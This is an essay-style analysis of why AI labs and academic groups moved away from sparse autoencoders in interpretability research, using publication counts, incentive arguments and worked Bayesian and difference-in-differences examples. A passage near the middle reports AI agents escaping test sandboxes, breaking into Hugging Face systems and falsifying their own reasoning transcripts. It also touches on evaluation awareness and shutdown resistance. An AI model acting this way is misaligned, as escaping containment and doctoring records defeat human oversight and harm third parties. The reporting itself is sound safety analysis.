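Commercial motives could explain both Goodfire's earlier support for SAEs and its later criticism of them. While Ember was its flagship, the company sold SAE tools and so gained by defending the method. On investor Sequoia Capital's podcast, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho discussed "breakthrough results in resolving superposition" with SAEs. If Goodfire then needed a new pitch, it would gain by declaring SAEs obsolete. Cammarata, whose work particularly interested Altman during the talks, now says that superposition was mostly a misunderstanding.

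These readings offer only weak support for the incentive explanation, which would have fit equally well if Goodfire had kept defending SAEs through 2026. The details of the record are more informative.

Goodfire had stopped mentioning SAEs in its pitch to investors eight months before Cammarata's essay appeared, so it did not need the essay to justify a new product. Cammarata had also spent many months on the research, so Goodfire is very unlikely to have commissioned it to impress a buyer who became interested that summer. The company could still have promoted the essay because investors in interpretability like to hear that networks are easier to understand than people thought.

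The neuron claim also has a commercial cost for Goodfire. A company can keep its best SAEs to itself, but anyone with a model's weights already has its neurons, and Goodfire has published an atlas of them. If Cammarata is right, customers and competitors can do without one of the things Goodfire used to sell. They would still need agents and computing power to study neurons in large numbers, and Goodfire can sell those.

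It is harder to tell whether evidence or commercial pressure drove the earlier change, from SAE latents to probes. A customer who wants to detect hallucinations will compare the available tools and pay for the one that works best. If that is a probe, Goodfire learns something about SAEs and at the same time comes under pressure to stop selling them. Researchers at a company with a chatbot can in principle separate the evidence from the company's commercial interests, but at Goodfire some of the evidence comes from customers' decisions about what to buy.

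## Universities and non-profit groups

University and non-profit researchers do not sell chatbots, so they are the closest thing to a comparison group. Their responses to the findings on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) varied. A Stanford group had doubted SAEs from early on, and a team at Apollo Research was already working on a replacement when the main negative results appeared. Researchers at MIT, EleutherAI and HSE University in Moscow continued to study SAEs or closely related methods.

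### Stanford's early doubts

In August 2024, less than three months after Anthropic published its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a Stanford researcher wrote on Twitter that the field was converging on SAEs prematurely, with no record of successes to justify it. The researcher advised the two people who led AxBench, a comparison of steering and detection methods that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025. The researcher repeats the criticism in *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song from June 2026 that mocks SAEs in one verse and the group's own methods in the next.

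Those methods test what a network stores by changing its activations. Suppose a model answers 16 to "2 × (3 + 5)" and 9 to "3 × (2 + 1)", and a researcher suspects that certain activations hold the sum in brackets. The researcher copies those activations from the second problem into the first. If the guess is right, the model now answers 6, which is 2 × (2 + 1). In 2023 the group introduced distributed alignment search, which learns which direction in the activations to swap. Like a linear probe, it usually needs someone to name the quantity in advance. The adviser concedes that such methods can find structure even in a random network, as Heap and colleagues found SAEs can.

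AxBench helps answer the earlier question of whether a group with no chatbot would choose the same kind of test as Google DeepMind. The Stanford group tested how well methods detect known concepts two months before Google DeepMind published its own comparison, so a company's need for a misuse detector cannot be the only reason for such tests. But the choice also suited the group, because methods that learn from labelled examples do well on known concepts, and Wu had already developed one for steering. The steering half of the test was a response to a claim by Anthropic, which had made SAEs famous with a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had not compared that demonstration with simply prompting the model.

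In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used neurons to trace circuits. About nine months later, Cammarata, at Goodfire, made a stronger case for neurons. A university group and a startup therefore both came to favour neurons, which we would not expect if each institution's business determined its replacement for SAEs.

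The Stanford group never depended on SAEs, so it is little help in explaining why teams abandoned them, but it closely observed others doing so. According to the adviser, negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs, and the change in attitudes was then "shockingly abrupt". This supports the imitation explanation, although it comes from someone whose own warning had gone unheeded. A defender of SAEs, agarriga, gives a similar account in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, which calls the turn away from SAEs an overcorrection and identifies Google DeepMind's announcement as the turning point. But the announcement came with new test results, so some readers may have changed their minds because of the evidence rather than because of who produced it.

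### Apollo Research's change of method

In December 2024, Apollo Research's *18-month update* described interpretability as one of the group's two areas of technical research, alongside testing models for deception. Lee Sharkey, one of Apollo's founders, had co-written a paper that introduced SAEs for language models independently of Anthropic and at about the same time. On 25 January 2025 Sharkey posted Apollo's first work on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights instead of its activations.

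AxBench appeared the same month, and Google DeepMind did not cut back its SAE research until March. A new method takes time to develop, so Sharkey and his colleagues probably started when little evidence against SAEs had been published. They also had no need to imitate Google DeepMind.

Universities and non-profit groups moved away from SAEs mostly for theoretical reasons. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (June 2025) argued that the field's "second wave", the period dominated by SAEs, had entered a crisis. SAE researchers had never clearly defined a feature, whereas parameter decomposition defines it as whatever property of an input activates a particular mechanism in the weights. The method was also meant to avoid the reconstruction error of SAEs.

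Some readers doubted that this was such a large change. One replaced "parameter" with "activation" in a passage of the post and thought the argument still worked. Another asked what would happen if researchers could explain most of the pieces but not a large one that remained. The unexplained part would then remain in a different form. Sharkey replied to the first commenter that parameter decomposition kept most of the second wave's ideas, was meant mainly to solve its anomalies, and did not yet amount to a third wave.

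Sharkey had left Apollo for Goodfire by 3 June 2025, according to *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025). Goodfire's commercial needs cannot explain why he changed methods, because he did so before he moved. They may help explain why the work continued, since Goodfire could afford to pay for it.

Apollo is a less useful comparison after that. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, citing growing market demand for its safety research and evaluations, and that it was setting up a separate product team (Apollo Research, 2026). *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes research on scheming, governance work, and a product that monitors coding agents. It is unclear whether these plans contributed to Sharkey's departure.

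### Groups that kept working on SAEs

Max Tegmark of MIT, Joshua Engels and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which was one of the most damaging results for SAEs but left open whether they might be useful for other tasks. Four months later, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defended latents that are active unusually often, which can look like a failure to achieve sparsity. All three researchers also worked on this second paper, so they were still studying how SAEs work, and one of them belonged to the Google DeepMind team that had just given such research a lower priority.

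At EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open language models, Nora Belrose and colleagues moved to close relatives of SAEs. In January 2025 they published *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, and in September they published another design, binary sparse coding, in which a latent is either on or off. Although they had accepted that transcoders were better than ordinary SAEs, they were still working on sparse dictionaries six months after Google DeepMind's announcement.

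These groups had close ties to the companies. In January 2025, for example, Tegmark and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman co-wrote a survey of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (led by Sharkey and Chughtai), with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Lindsey and Nanda later announced their teams' changes of direction.

Korznikov and colleagues are a more independent case, because their study of random baselines came from HSE University and other institutions and had no authors from the companies compared here. In March 2025, several of them had used SAEs to look for latents involved in reasoning, and Korznikov also worked on a new SAE design that year. By February 2026 they knew about the negative results and cited them, but they responded by criticising the benchmarks and offering their random baselines as a check for future SAE designs. We would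 not expect this group to have kept working on SAEs if the shared findings had given every well-informed researcher a strong reason to stop.

There were also scientific arguments for continuing to use SAEs. In June 2025, Peng and other university researchers argued that SAEs were suited to discovering unknown concepts but not to acting on known ones. In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* challenged AxBench, finding that SAEs steered about as well as the benchmark's version of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, when their latents were labelled differently. But it agrees that SAEs are not the cure-all that people once hoped for.

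### Counting SAE papers

The best available count comes from the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, who sorted 138 SAE studies by main topic. The table includes three of their eight topics.

| Publication year | All SAE studies | SAE design | Safety and alignment | Speech and multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 53 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 2026 (to 12 October) | 66 | 10 | 9 | 11 |

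The total number of studies kept rising, but the share mainly about SAE design fell from 28% in 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. Studies applying SAEs to speech and images made up much of the latest increase. Researchers outside the companies may therefore have shifted effort from improving SAEs to using them, a milder version of Google DeepMind's first move.

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a growth curve. They selected studies for a survey of language research and dated each one by the version they cite. For instance, they count Heap and colleagues' paper on random models under 2026, when a conference published it, though it first appeared in January 2025. So some of the apparent growth after March 2025 is work that researchers had finished earlier.

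Mechanistic interpretability as a whole was also expanding. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted 100 papers on the subject at five leading AI conferences in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, while the total number of papers at those conferences rose by a little over a third.

Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, report that submissions to their workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. AI tools that make papers easier to write probably account for part of this increase. Single-author submissions, which tended to contain more AI-generated text, rose from 9% to 24% of the total. Submissions with more than one author still grew from about 130 to about 610.

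The field is growing so fast that the number of papers about SAEs could rise even as SAEs became much less popular. Workshop submissions grew 5.6-fold between 2024 and 2026, so even if the share about SAEs had fallen by four-fifths, the number about SAEs would have risen slightly. These counts make a collapse of academic SAE research after March 2025 unlikely, but they do not separate universities from companies, so they cannot show whether academics were more likely than companies to keep working on SAEs.

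### What academic researchers stand to gain

Academic researchers need to publish something new, and with SAEs they can propose another design, apply an existing one to a new subject, or show that one fails. Criticism can be particularly rewarding for a small group. The Stanford group built AxBench in a few months on what its adviser calls a "shoestring budget". The adviser complains that Anthropic's ideas get attention regardless, while other researchers usually have to do well on a benchmark to be noticed. Academic incentives therefore contributed to the negative findings of early 2025, and commercial incentives may have contributed to some of Google DeepMind's.

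Students also have a reason to work on whatever the companies are hiring for. Engels and Kantamneni, who led the probing study, both went on to work with the companies' teams. Goodfire says its staff includes professors on leave. Before 2025, the prospect of a job would have encouraged students to learn about SAEs, and the adviser recalls junior researchers who thought no other approach to interpretability was conceivable. After the companies moved away from SAEs, it would have encouraged students to do the same.

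Companies also help shape the academic agenda through meetings. In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic brought together academic and industry researchers to discuss the next five years of interpretability. In a paper written for the meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) asked for deeper theory, more practical successes and less dependence on AI safety. Potts noted that people had noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery from its behaviour and corrected it through training and prompts, apparently without help from interpretability.

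A company's safety team could hardly follow the advice to rely less on AI safety, but a university group can study language or human thought instead. Funders may limit that freedom. Potts says narrow views of interpretability's purpose can affect funding, but gives no example of a funder favouring or rejecting SAEs.

### The cost of continuing

An SAE project can be very expensive if a group trains its own SAEs, or almost free if it uses existing ones. *Methodological disaster zone* estimates that repeating the training for Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope would cost $210,000 to $350,000. This excludes the cost of running the language models and storing their activations, and it may be too low because it assumes faster arithmetic than Google probably used. Few university groups could pay that much to find out whether a method works.

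Universities and non-profit groups don't have to train their own SAEs, because Google released its SAEs for free. Researchers can also use SAEBench, a project listed by MATS, to compare hundreds of open-source SAEs on standard measures. Training a new SAE can be cheap on a small scale. Korznikov and colleagues used free code and open models, and needed about 12 hours on a single A100 chip to train each SAE. At the hourly rates in the Gemma Scope estimate, that is roughly $14 to $24 per SAE, although their study required many of them.

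A research group might therefore continue with SAEs because it believes in them, or because a student can finish a project with free materials in a few months. Either reason would lead to the same papers. In the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, at least 64 of the 138 studies used or compared existing SAEs and did not mainly aim to build new ones. We would expect this if free tools kept the research going, but also if scientists thought existing SAEs were good enough.

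A group's choice of project reveals more about its scientific judgement when the project takes more effort. EleutherAI's work on new designs is therefore somewhat better evidence of confidence in sparse dictionaries than another study of Google's SAEs would be. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, which made such studies easier.

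## Testing the explanations against the record

No two institutions moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in exactly the same way. The table shows when each one did so and whether it stopped improving SAEs, stopped using them as a tool, or gave up the goal of full understanding.

| Institution | Date | Kind of move | What replaced SAEs | Reasons stated | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
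| Google DeepMind | March 2025 | Cut research on improving SAEs | Linear probes, comparisons between models | SAEs did badly on practical tasks | Sells Gemini |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Gave up full understanding | The simplest method that works on a proxy task | More capable models, slow progress | Sells Gemini |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | New method, same goal; SAEs still a tool | Weight-sparse models | Earlier circuits hid computation | Sells ChatGPT |
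| Anthropic | During 2026, announced in December | Gave full understanding a lower priority; SAEs still a tool | Steering vectors, natural language autoencoders, Jacobian lens | Urgent safety work, less visible reasoning, incidents | Sells Claude, plans to list its shares |
| Goodfire | Between July 2025 and February 2026 | Dropped SAEs as its main product | Probes, parameter decomposition, later neurons | SAE classifiers sometimes did worse; neurons are readable | Sells interpretability |
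| Apollo Research (Sharkey's group) | January 2025 | New method, same goal | Parameter decomposition | No clear definition of a feature, reconstruction error | Non-profit at the time |
| EleutherAI | January 2025 | Changed to close relatives of SAEs | Transcoders, binary sparse coding | Transcoders were easier to interpret | Non-profit |
| Stanford group | January 2026 | Had never relied on SAEs | Neurons | Neurons are as sparse as latents | No product |
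| HSE University and partners | None | Kept studying SAEs | – | The benchmarks were at fault | No product |

Only Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their goal, putting other aims ahead of full understanding, and hardly anyone has clearly stopped using SAEs altogether. An explanation therefore has to cover both why so many teams stopped expecting SAEs to deliver full understanding and why they then went in such different directions.

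### Timing

If shared evidence was the main cause, teams should have moved away from SAEs soon after learning of the findings. Google DeepMind's first move fits this well, since its researchers helped produce two of the negative results and acted within weeks of the second. The other dates fit less well. Sharkey's group moved before most of the results existed, and Anthropic and Goodfire defended SAEs or related methods for months afterwards.

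Ignorance of the defects of SAEs does not explain the delay at Anthropic. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues referred readers to the joint survey of January 2025 for a list of those defects, and researchers at both companies had co-written that survey. Both teams therefore had the list, even if the researchers did not all agree with every paragraph.

Anthropic may have interpreted the same evidence differently. It had just published its work on circuit tracing with transcoders, and those promising results may have given it less reason to stop.

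The incentive explanation predicts that laboratories change strategy around product launches, reorganisations and funding rounds. Goodfire's change of pitch between two funding rounds seems to fit, but it is weak evidence because a startup mostly describes its strategy to the public when it raises money. Outsiders would therefore date almost any change to the next round.

The order of events at Google DeepMind fits two explanations. *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, the team's series of posts, lists a call for applied interpretability researchers immediately before the post on negative results. Conmy and Nanda wrote the call and co-wrote the post on negative results, so they probably knew how badly SAEs were doing when they advertised the jobs. Their disappointment may have led to the applied work, or a plan to do more applied work may have led them to test SAEs on practical tasks.

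### Groups without a product

The incentive explanation does not easily account for Sharkey's group, which was among the first to move away from SAEs and had no product to protect. It is also hard to explain by shared evidence alone why some groups stayed. Researchers at HSE University knew the negative results and kept studying SAEs, as did Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark in *Steering LLMs?*. Neither study has authors from the companies compared here, so these two groups come closest to the ideal comparison of informed, unconnected researchers with nothing to sell.

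This comparison is biased, though, because university groups that kept working on SAEs are much easier to find than those that stopped. A group that loses interest writes its next paper about something else without announcing the change. Companies with well-known teams do announce such decisions, so the public record probably exaggerates the difference between companies and universities.

Outside groups with close ties to a company did not always move away from SAEs either. In May 2026 the website Neuronpedia announced both a collaboration with Anthropic on natural language autoencoders and the addition of more SAEs. David Chanin, who had described feature absorption in 2024, co-wrote the post. This is weak evidence against imitation, because Neuronpedia is a website for browsing latents and its team has other reasons to keep adding them.

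The Danish study also bears on whether a better SAE would bring teams back. Jørgensen and Hansen found evidence that steering may not require very sparse SAEs. But their better steering scores came from a supervised way of choosing latents, not from a better SAE, and the need for supervision removes some of the original appeal of SAEs. There is no public sign that the result has brought any company back, but it is a weak test of Google DeepMind's promise to reconsider, because the team had asked for progress on the core problems of SAEs.

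### Where the teams went

The Stanford group and Goodfire had both come to favour neurons by 10 November 2026. Thirteen days later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers connected with Anthropic's fellows programme, also argued for neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. This agreement between a university, a startup and a programme run by a chatbot company is hard to explain if each institution's business determined its method.

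Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors and steering vectors. They chose neurons using the texts that activated them most, automatic descriptions, and the Jacobian lens, which showed how the neurons affected the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

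The detection result resembles the one that counted heavily against SAEs in early 2025, yet Shone and Dunlap present it as encouraging because neurons come with the model, whereas an SAE has to learn a dictionary first. Researchers were evidently weighing a method's performance against the work needed to obtain it, and a method that takes almost no work can be worth having even if a probe outperforms it.

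Work on two other replacements also came from more than one institution. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, Slava Chalnev invented natural language autoencoders independently of Anthropic's team. Drori, in Anthropic's fellows programme, did follow-up work on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, as did Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim. Heimersheim had been at Apollo Research in January 2025. The pair hoped to use the sparse models to develop tools that would work on ordinary models once someone found a suitable way to split up the ordinary models' weights.

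The employer's influence is clearer in the problems teams chose, which mostly concerned the company's own models or its customers' models. But each company had access to those models that its rivals lacked, so a safety researcher with no interest in revenue would have been drawn to much the same work.

The careers of Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels make an unusually close comparison because, as joint first authors of the 2025 probing study, they knew the same evidence in equal detail. Kantamneni then helped Anthropic build natural language autoencoders, which, like SAEs, learn by reconstructing activations. Engels joined Google DeepMind's team and co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends judging methods by their usefulness on tasks rather than by approximation error.

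Kantamneni and Engels found the same weaknesses in SAEs, then took up different kinds of work at different companies. The companies may not have caused this difference, since both researchers chose where to work and may have picked employers whose research they already preferred. The comparison does show that the evidence against SAEs was compatible with either direction.

### Three common shocks

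The first change that affected all the laboratories was that models became more capable. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, before 2025 researchers had seen only minor hints of models behaving differently when tested. In the talk that followed the post, Nanda said that nobody could have studied such behaviour properly a year earlier. Now it was an urgent problem that researchers could study with simple tools, while fully explaining a model's behaviour was getting harder.

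Every company with a frontier model faced this change within months, so several could have turned towards practical work independently. University researchers felt it less directly, because they can rarely examine the activations of the newest closed models. The change fits Google DeepMind's new goal in December 2025 and the start of Anthropic's move to a new goal. It doesn't explain the March 2025 decision, which relied on tests of Gemma 2, a small open model from the previous year. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI kept the ambitious goal despite facing the same change.

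The shock also produced new evidence about SAEs. When Anthropic wanted to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did not beat a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to make such steering easier. This task mattered because models had become more capable, so in cases like this the effects of a common shock cannot be cleanly separated from those of shared evidence.

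The second shock was a decline in monitorability, the extent to which people can catch problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning. Lindsey cites Anthropic's own findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Two competitors observed the same trend, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

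Reading a chain of thought takes very little effort, and while it works, researchers have little reason to use anything more complicated. Google DeepMind's investigation of shutdown resistance stopped at reading the chain of thought for that reason. Once the written reasoning becomes less informative, every company needs tools that read activations directly. SAEs do this, so the change should have revived interest in them if companies still trusted them.

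Anthropic instead put its effort into natural language autoencoders, which are expensive to run, and into the Jacobian lens, so cost alone can't explain why it did not return to SAEs. Declining monitorability explains why Anthropic wanted interpretability tools, and its own disappointing experiments with SAEs probably explain why it chose other methods. The two reports concern models from 2026, so they can't have influenced any of the moves made in 2025.

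The third shock was a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted without permission. In July, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with a message board the agents had used.

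The agents had looked into how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts. METR found small but successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. It could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

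After an incident like this, a company has to explain within weeks what its model was trying to do. Nanda described this need in December 2025, using the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code. Someone would have to establish whether the model was merely confused before anyone could respond properly.

Anthropic and OpenAI each had their own incidents to explain, so the same need arose at both companies without either having to copy the other. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has invested heavily in investigating Claude's cybersecurity incidents and another incident during testing with the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire while their staff were investigating the company's breaches.

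Henry takes the Hugging Face break-in as an argument for reading models' internals. OpenAI's report also supports using a less expensive method, chain-of-thought monitoring. It states that the company's monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The incident therefore strongly supports doing practical safety work, but gives less support to using interpretability for it.

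None of these shocks can explain the moves of January to March 2025, because those moves came first. The shocks explain much better why two companies later changed their goals. The loss of confidence in SAEs and the turn to immediate safety work may therefore have had different main causes, even though both involved many of the same people within two years.

### The choice of harmful intent as a test

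Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests is the clearest case in which a company's interests might have influenced the verdict on SAEs through the choice of task. Smith and colleagues wanted a task that other people cared about, and a chatbot company cares about detecting harmful requests because missing disguised ones allows misuse and flagging innocent ones irritates customers.

The test measured both false positives and false negatives. Its unfamiliar prompts included some that only look toxic, a type chatbots often refuse by mistake, and others from an internal chat training set. A product team designing a misuse filter would have wanted a very similar test, and so would a researcher worried about people using AI to do harm. The choice of task is therefore weak evidence of anyone's motive.

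A commercial interest in misuse could have led the team to study harmful intent most closely, but it had little effect on the general finding that simpler methods detect known concepts better. SAEs also did badly in two other studies from early 2025, in which Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets. The task in one of those datasets was to identify whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, which is of no obvious use to a chatbot business.

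Goodfire is a more direct case of a product influencing research. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* mentions that the company had prioritised steering performance in its recent SAEs. Ember's customers were paying to adjust models, so steering was a sensible thing to optimise. The post supports this choice because it favours SAEs trained for useful tasks and not only for low reconstruction error. The commercial incentive pushed SAE research in a direction that independent critics also recommended.

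### Shared authors and changes of employer

Author lists show that these institutions were not independent cases. Bilal Chughtai, who co-led the survey by Sharkey and colleagues, was at Apollo Research in January 2025 and by December had co-written Google DeepMind's statement on pragmatic interpretability.

Like the probing study, the unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues came through the MATS mentoring programme and was partly the work of Google DeepMind's team. The steering study came from Stanford and had no co-author from the company. But the December statement names one of its co-authors, Christopher Potts, along with Jack Lindsey and Sam Marks of Anthropic, among the people who had made the same arguments earlier and influenced the team.

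The record supports two apparent moves to Anthropic. Kantamneni was at MIT at the time of the probing study and is the contact author, with an Anthropic address, for the May 2026 paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The November 2025 paper by Gao and colleagues lists Dan Mossing's affiliation as OpenAI. Mossing is also an author of the May 2026 paper, which lists Anthropic as its only affiliation.

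Neither paper states when or why Mossing changed employer. If the move was complete by May, Mossing no longer leads OpenAI's interpretability team, and a preference for simple, practical methods is poor evidence of what that team wanted afterwards. Mossing worked on sparse models at OpenAI and then on natural language autoencoders at Anthropic. As with Kantamneni and Engels, the employer's programme may have mattered more than the researcher's earlier method, although one name in a long author list is not enough to establish that.

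Some of the connections are older than language-model SAEs. In 2023 ten people at OpenAI published a method for using language models to explain neurons. The ten, named in the reference list of *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), include Nick Cammarata, Dan Mossing, Leo Gao and Jeff Wu. Cammarata is now at Goodfire, Gao was still at OpenAI in late 2025, and Mossing and Wu were both at Anthropic by May 2026. People from this team thus helped three companies pursue neurons, sparse weights and natural language autoencoders.

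Because of these connections, agreement among the researchers is weaker evidence, but their disagreements are more informative. Researchers with the same training who had read the same work chose different research directions, so something other than the findings on SAEs must explain the difference. It could have been their employers' needs, the models they had access to, or their own taste.

The connections also do not imply a bias against SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that their results were discouraging because they had really wanted SAEs to win. Each promising result disappeared when they tried harder to build a strong rival method. A dependent study can be sound, but it would be a mistake to count it as independent confirmation.

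### A worked example with linked companies

The size of that mistake depends on how strongly one team's decision influences another's. This example uses only invented figures to compare shared evidence with incentives as the main reason four companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Goodfire) stopped treating SAEs as their main method.

Suppose that the two explanations start at even odds, and that a company would make this change with probability 0.8 under shared evidence and 0.4 under incentives. Each company's move then doubles the odds in favour of shared evidence. If the four had decided independently, the odds would be

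(0.8 / 0.4)⁴ = 16

which is 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

Now suppose that after the first company moves, each of the others has a probability *c* of following it, whatever the underlying cause. Otherwise it decides for itself as before. Its probability of moving becomes

c + (1 − c) × 0.8 under shared evidence

c + (1 − c) × 0.4 under incentives

If *c* is 0.5, these are 0.9 and 0.7. The first company's move still doubles the odds, but each later one multiplies them by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. The result is

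2 × (0.9 / 0.7)³ ≈ 4.3

Four linked companies provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and the probability of shared evidence falls from 94% to 81%.

The record also includes a group at HSE University that has no authors from these companies and kept studying SAEs. If its continued work had a probability of 0.2 under the shared-evidence explanation and 0.6 under the incentives explanation, this evidence would divide the odds of shared evidence over incentives by three.

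| Chance that a later company simply follows | Odds for shared evidence after the four companies | Odds after adding the HSE group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

Someone who wrongly treated the four companies as independent would still favour shared evidence over incentives by more than 5 to 1 after including the HSE group, which would barely change the result. The two explanations are nearly level if the companies are moderately linked, and incentives are slightly ahead if the links are strong. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore change which explanation one favours, as well as how confident one is in it.

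The example also leaves out common shocks. Suppose a common shock made the companies' moves as likely as shared evidence did (0.8), and the HSE group's persistence as likely as incentives did (0.6). The common shock would then be favored over shared evidence by 3 to 1 in every row of the table. But 0.8 is on the high side, because the first of the four moves came in March 2025, before the shocks that could explain it. At 0.4, shared evidence would again be favored in the middle row, by 1.4 to 1.

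## Collecting the evidence that is missing

Measurements could replace many of the invented probabilities in that example. Outsiders could collect some of these measurements from public archives within weeks. Others require a company's cooperation or a court order, and some depend on decisions the teams have not yet made.

### Papers, job advertisements and filings

The easiest study would measure, for each team and each quarter since 2023, the share of interpretability papers that use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Existing counts do not separate companies from universities. The researchers would also have to record whether each paper tries to improve SAEs, uses them as a tool, or only compares another method with them. Otherwise, a paper in which a linear probe outperforms SAEs would count as continued interest in them.

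If the share of papers on sparse autoencoders fell at companies and universities at the same time, that would suggest shared evidence or a common shock. A fall only at companies would suggest that incentives were the cause, and a fall that spread from one admired team would suggest imitation. But the numbers would be small. In a team that publishes five papers a quarter, one paper changes the share by 20 percentage points. Publication delays and approval rules would also distort the count.

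The same count for system cards would record which method produced each interpretability finding. It would better show which methods a company relies on when it has a deadline, but each company publishes only a few cards a year and chooses what goes into them.

Job advertisements may reveal a change sooner, because they describe work a team plans to do. Researchers could use archived copies to find out when a team stopped asking for experience with SAEs and started asking for people to build monitors. If this happened before the team knew of the negative results, that would support the incentive explanation. But managers reuse old text and keep the wording broad to attract applicants, and a team with no vacancies leaves no record.

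Share-offering documents are the least promising of the three. A company might list interpretability in one as a product, a cost or a protection against some risk, and comparing successive drafts would show when that description changed. However, lawyers write these documents for investors, and Mowshowitz describes them as mostly repetitive boilerplate.

### Difference-in-differences

A fall in SAE papers at one company means little unless we know what would have happened there anyway. Difference-in-differences estimates this from the change at institutions that were not exposed to the same pressure:

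effect = (after − before, exposed) − (after − before, not exposed)

Suppose that a laboratory moves its interpretability team into a product division, and the share of the team's papers that use SAEs falls from 60% to 20%. Over the same period the share at universities falls from 40% to 30%. The estimate is

(20 − 60) − (30 − 40) = −40 + 10 = −30

so the reorganisation appears to have lowered the share by 30 points. No extra fall would count against the incentive explanation.

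A study would need a dated change in commercial pressure between the two measurements, such as a reorganisation or a new product deadline. Owning a chatbot does not qualify, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already had chatbots when they were investing in SAEs.

The estimate relies on an assumption called parallel trends, which *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines as

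E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰)

*Y*₀⁰ and *Y*₁⁰ are what the outcomes before and after would have been if nobody had been exposed, *A* records who was exposed, and E is an average. In the example, the assumption is that the laboratory's share would also have fallen by 10 points without the reorganisation. Nobody can observe that, so *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls the assumption untestable.

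The assumption also depends on whether the decline is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. The universities lost 10 points, a quarter of their SAE share. If the laboratory would also have lost a quarter of its share without the reorganisation, it would have fallen to 45%, and the estimated effect of the reorganisation would be 25 points instead of 30.

Some authors list separately the assumption that outside events affect both groups equally. For SAEs this is probably the weakest assumption, because the common shocks affected companies with frontier models more directly than they affected universities. If those shocks alone would have lowered the laboratory's share by 20 points more than the universities', the reorganisation would account for only 10 of the 30 points.

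Managers also choose when to reorganise. If they moved the team because its SAE work was already failing, the share would have fallen without the move. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) works out when the method remains valid despite this kind of choice. The weaker the assumptions about how institutions came to be exposed, the stronger the assumptions must be about how their outcomes would have changed over time.

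*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends plotting the gap between the groups in each period before the exposure, checking whether such a plot could have revealed a serious difference in trends, and reporting how much the trends would have to differ to change the conclusion. For SAEs, the plot would cover only about five quarters before the moves of early 2025, with few papers in most of them.

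### Why five institutions are too few

Even a large estimate could be due to chance. A permutation test checks this by pretending that different institutions had been exposed and recalculating the estimate each time. With *G* institutions, of which *G*₁ were exposed, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) gives the number of possible assignments as

G! / (G₁! (G − G₁)!)

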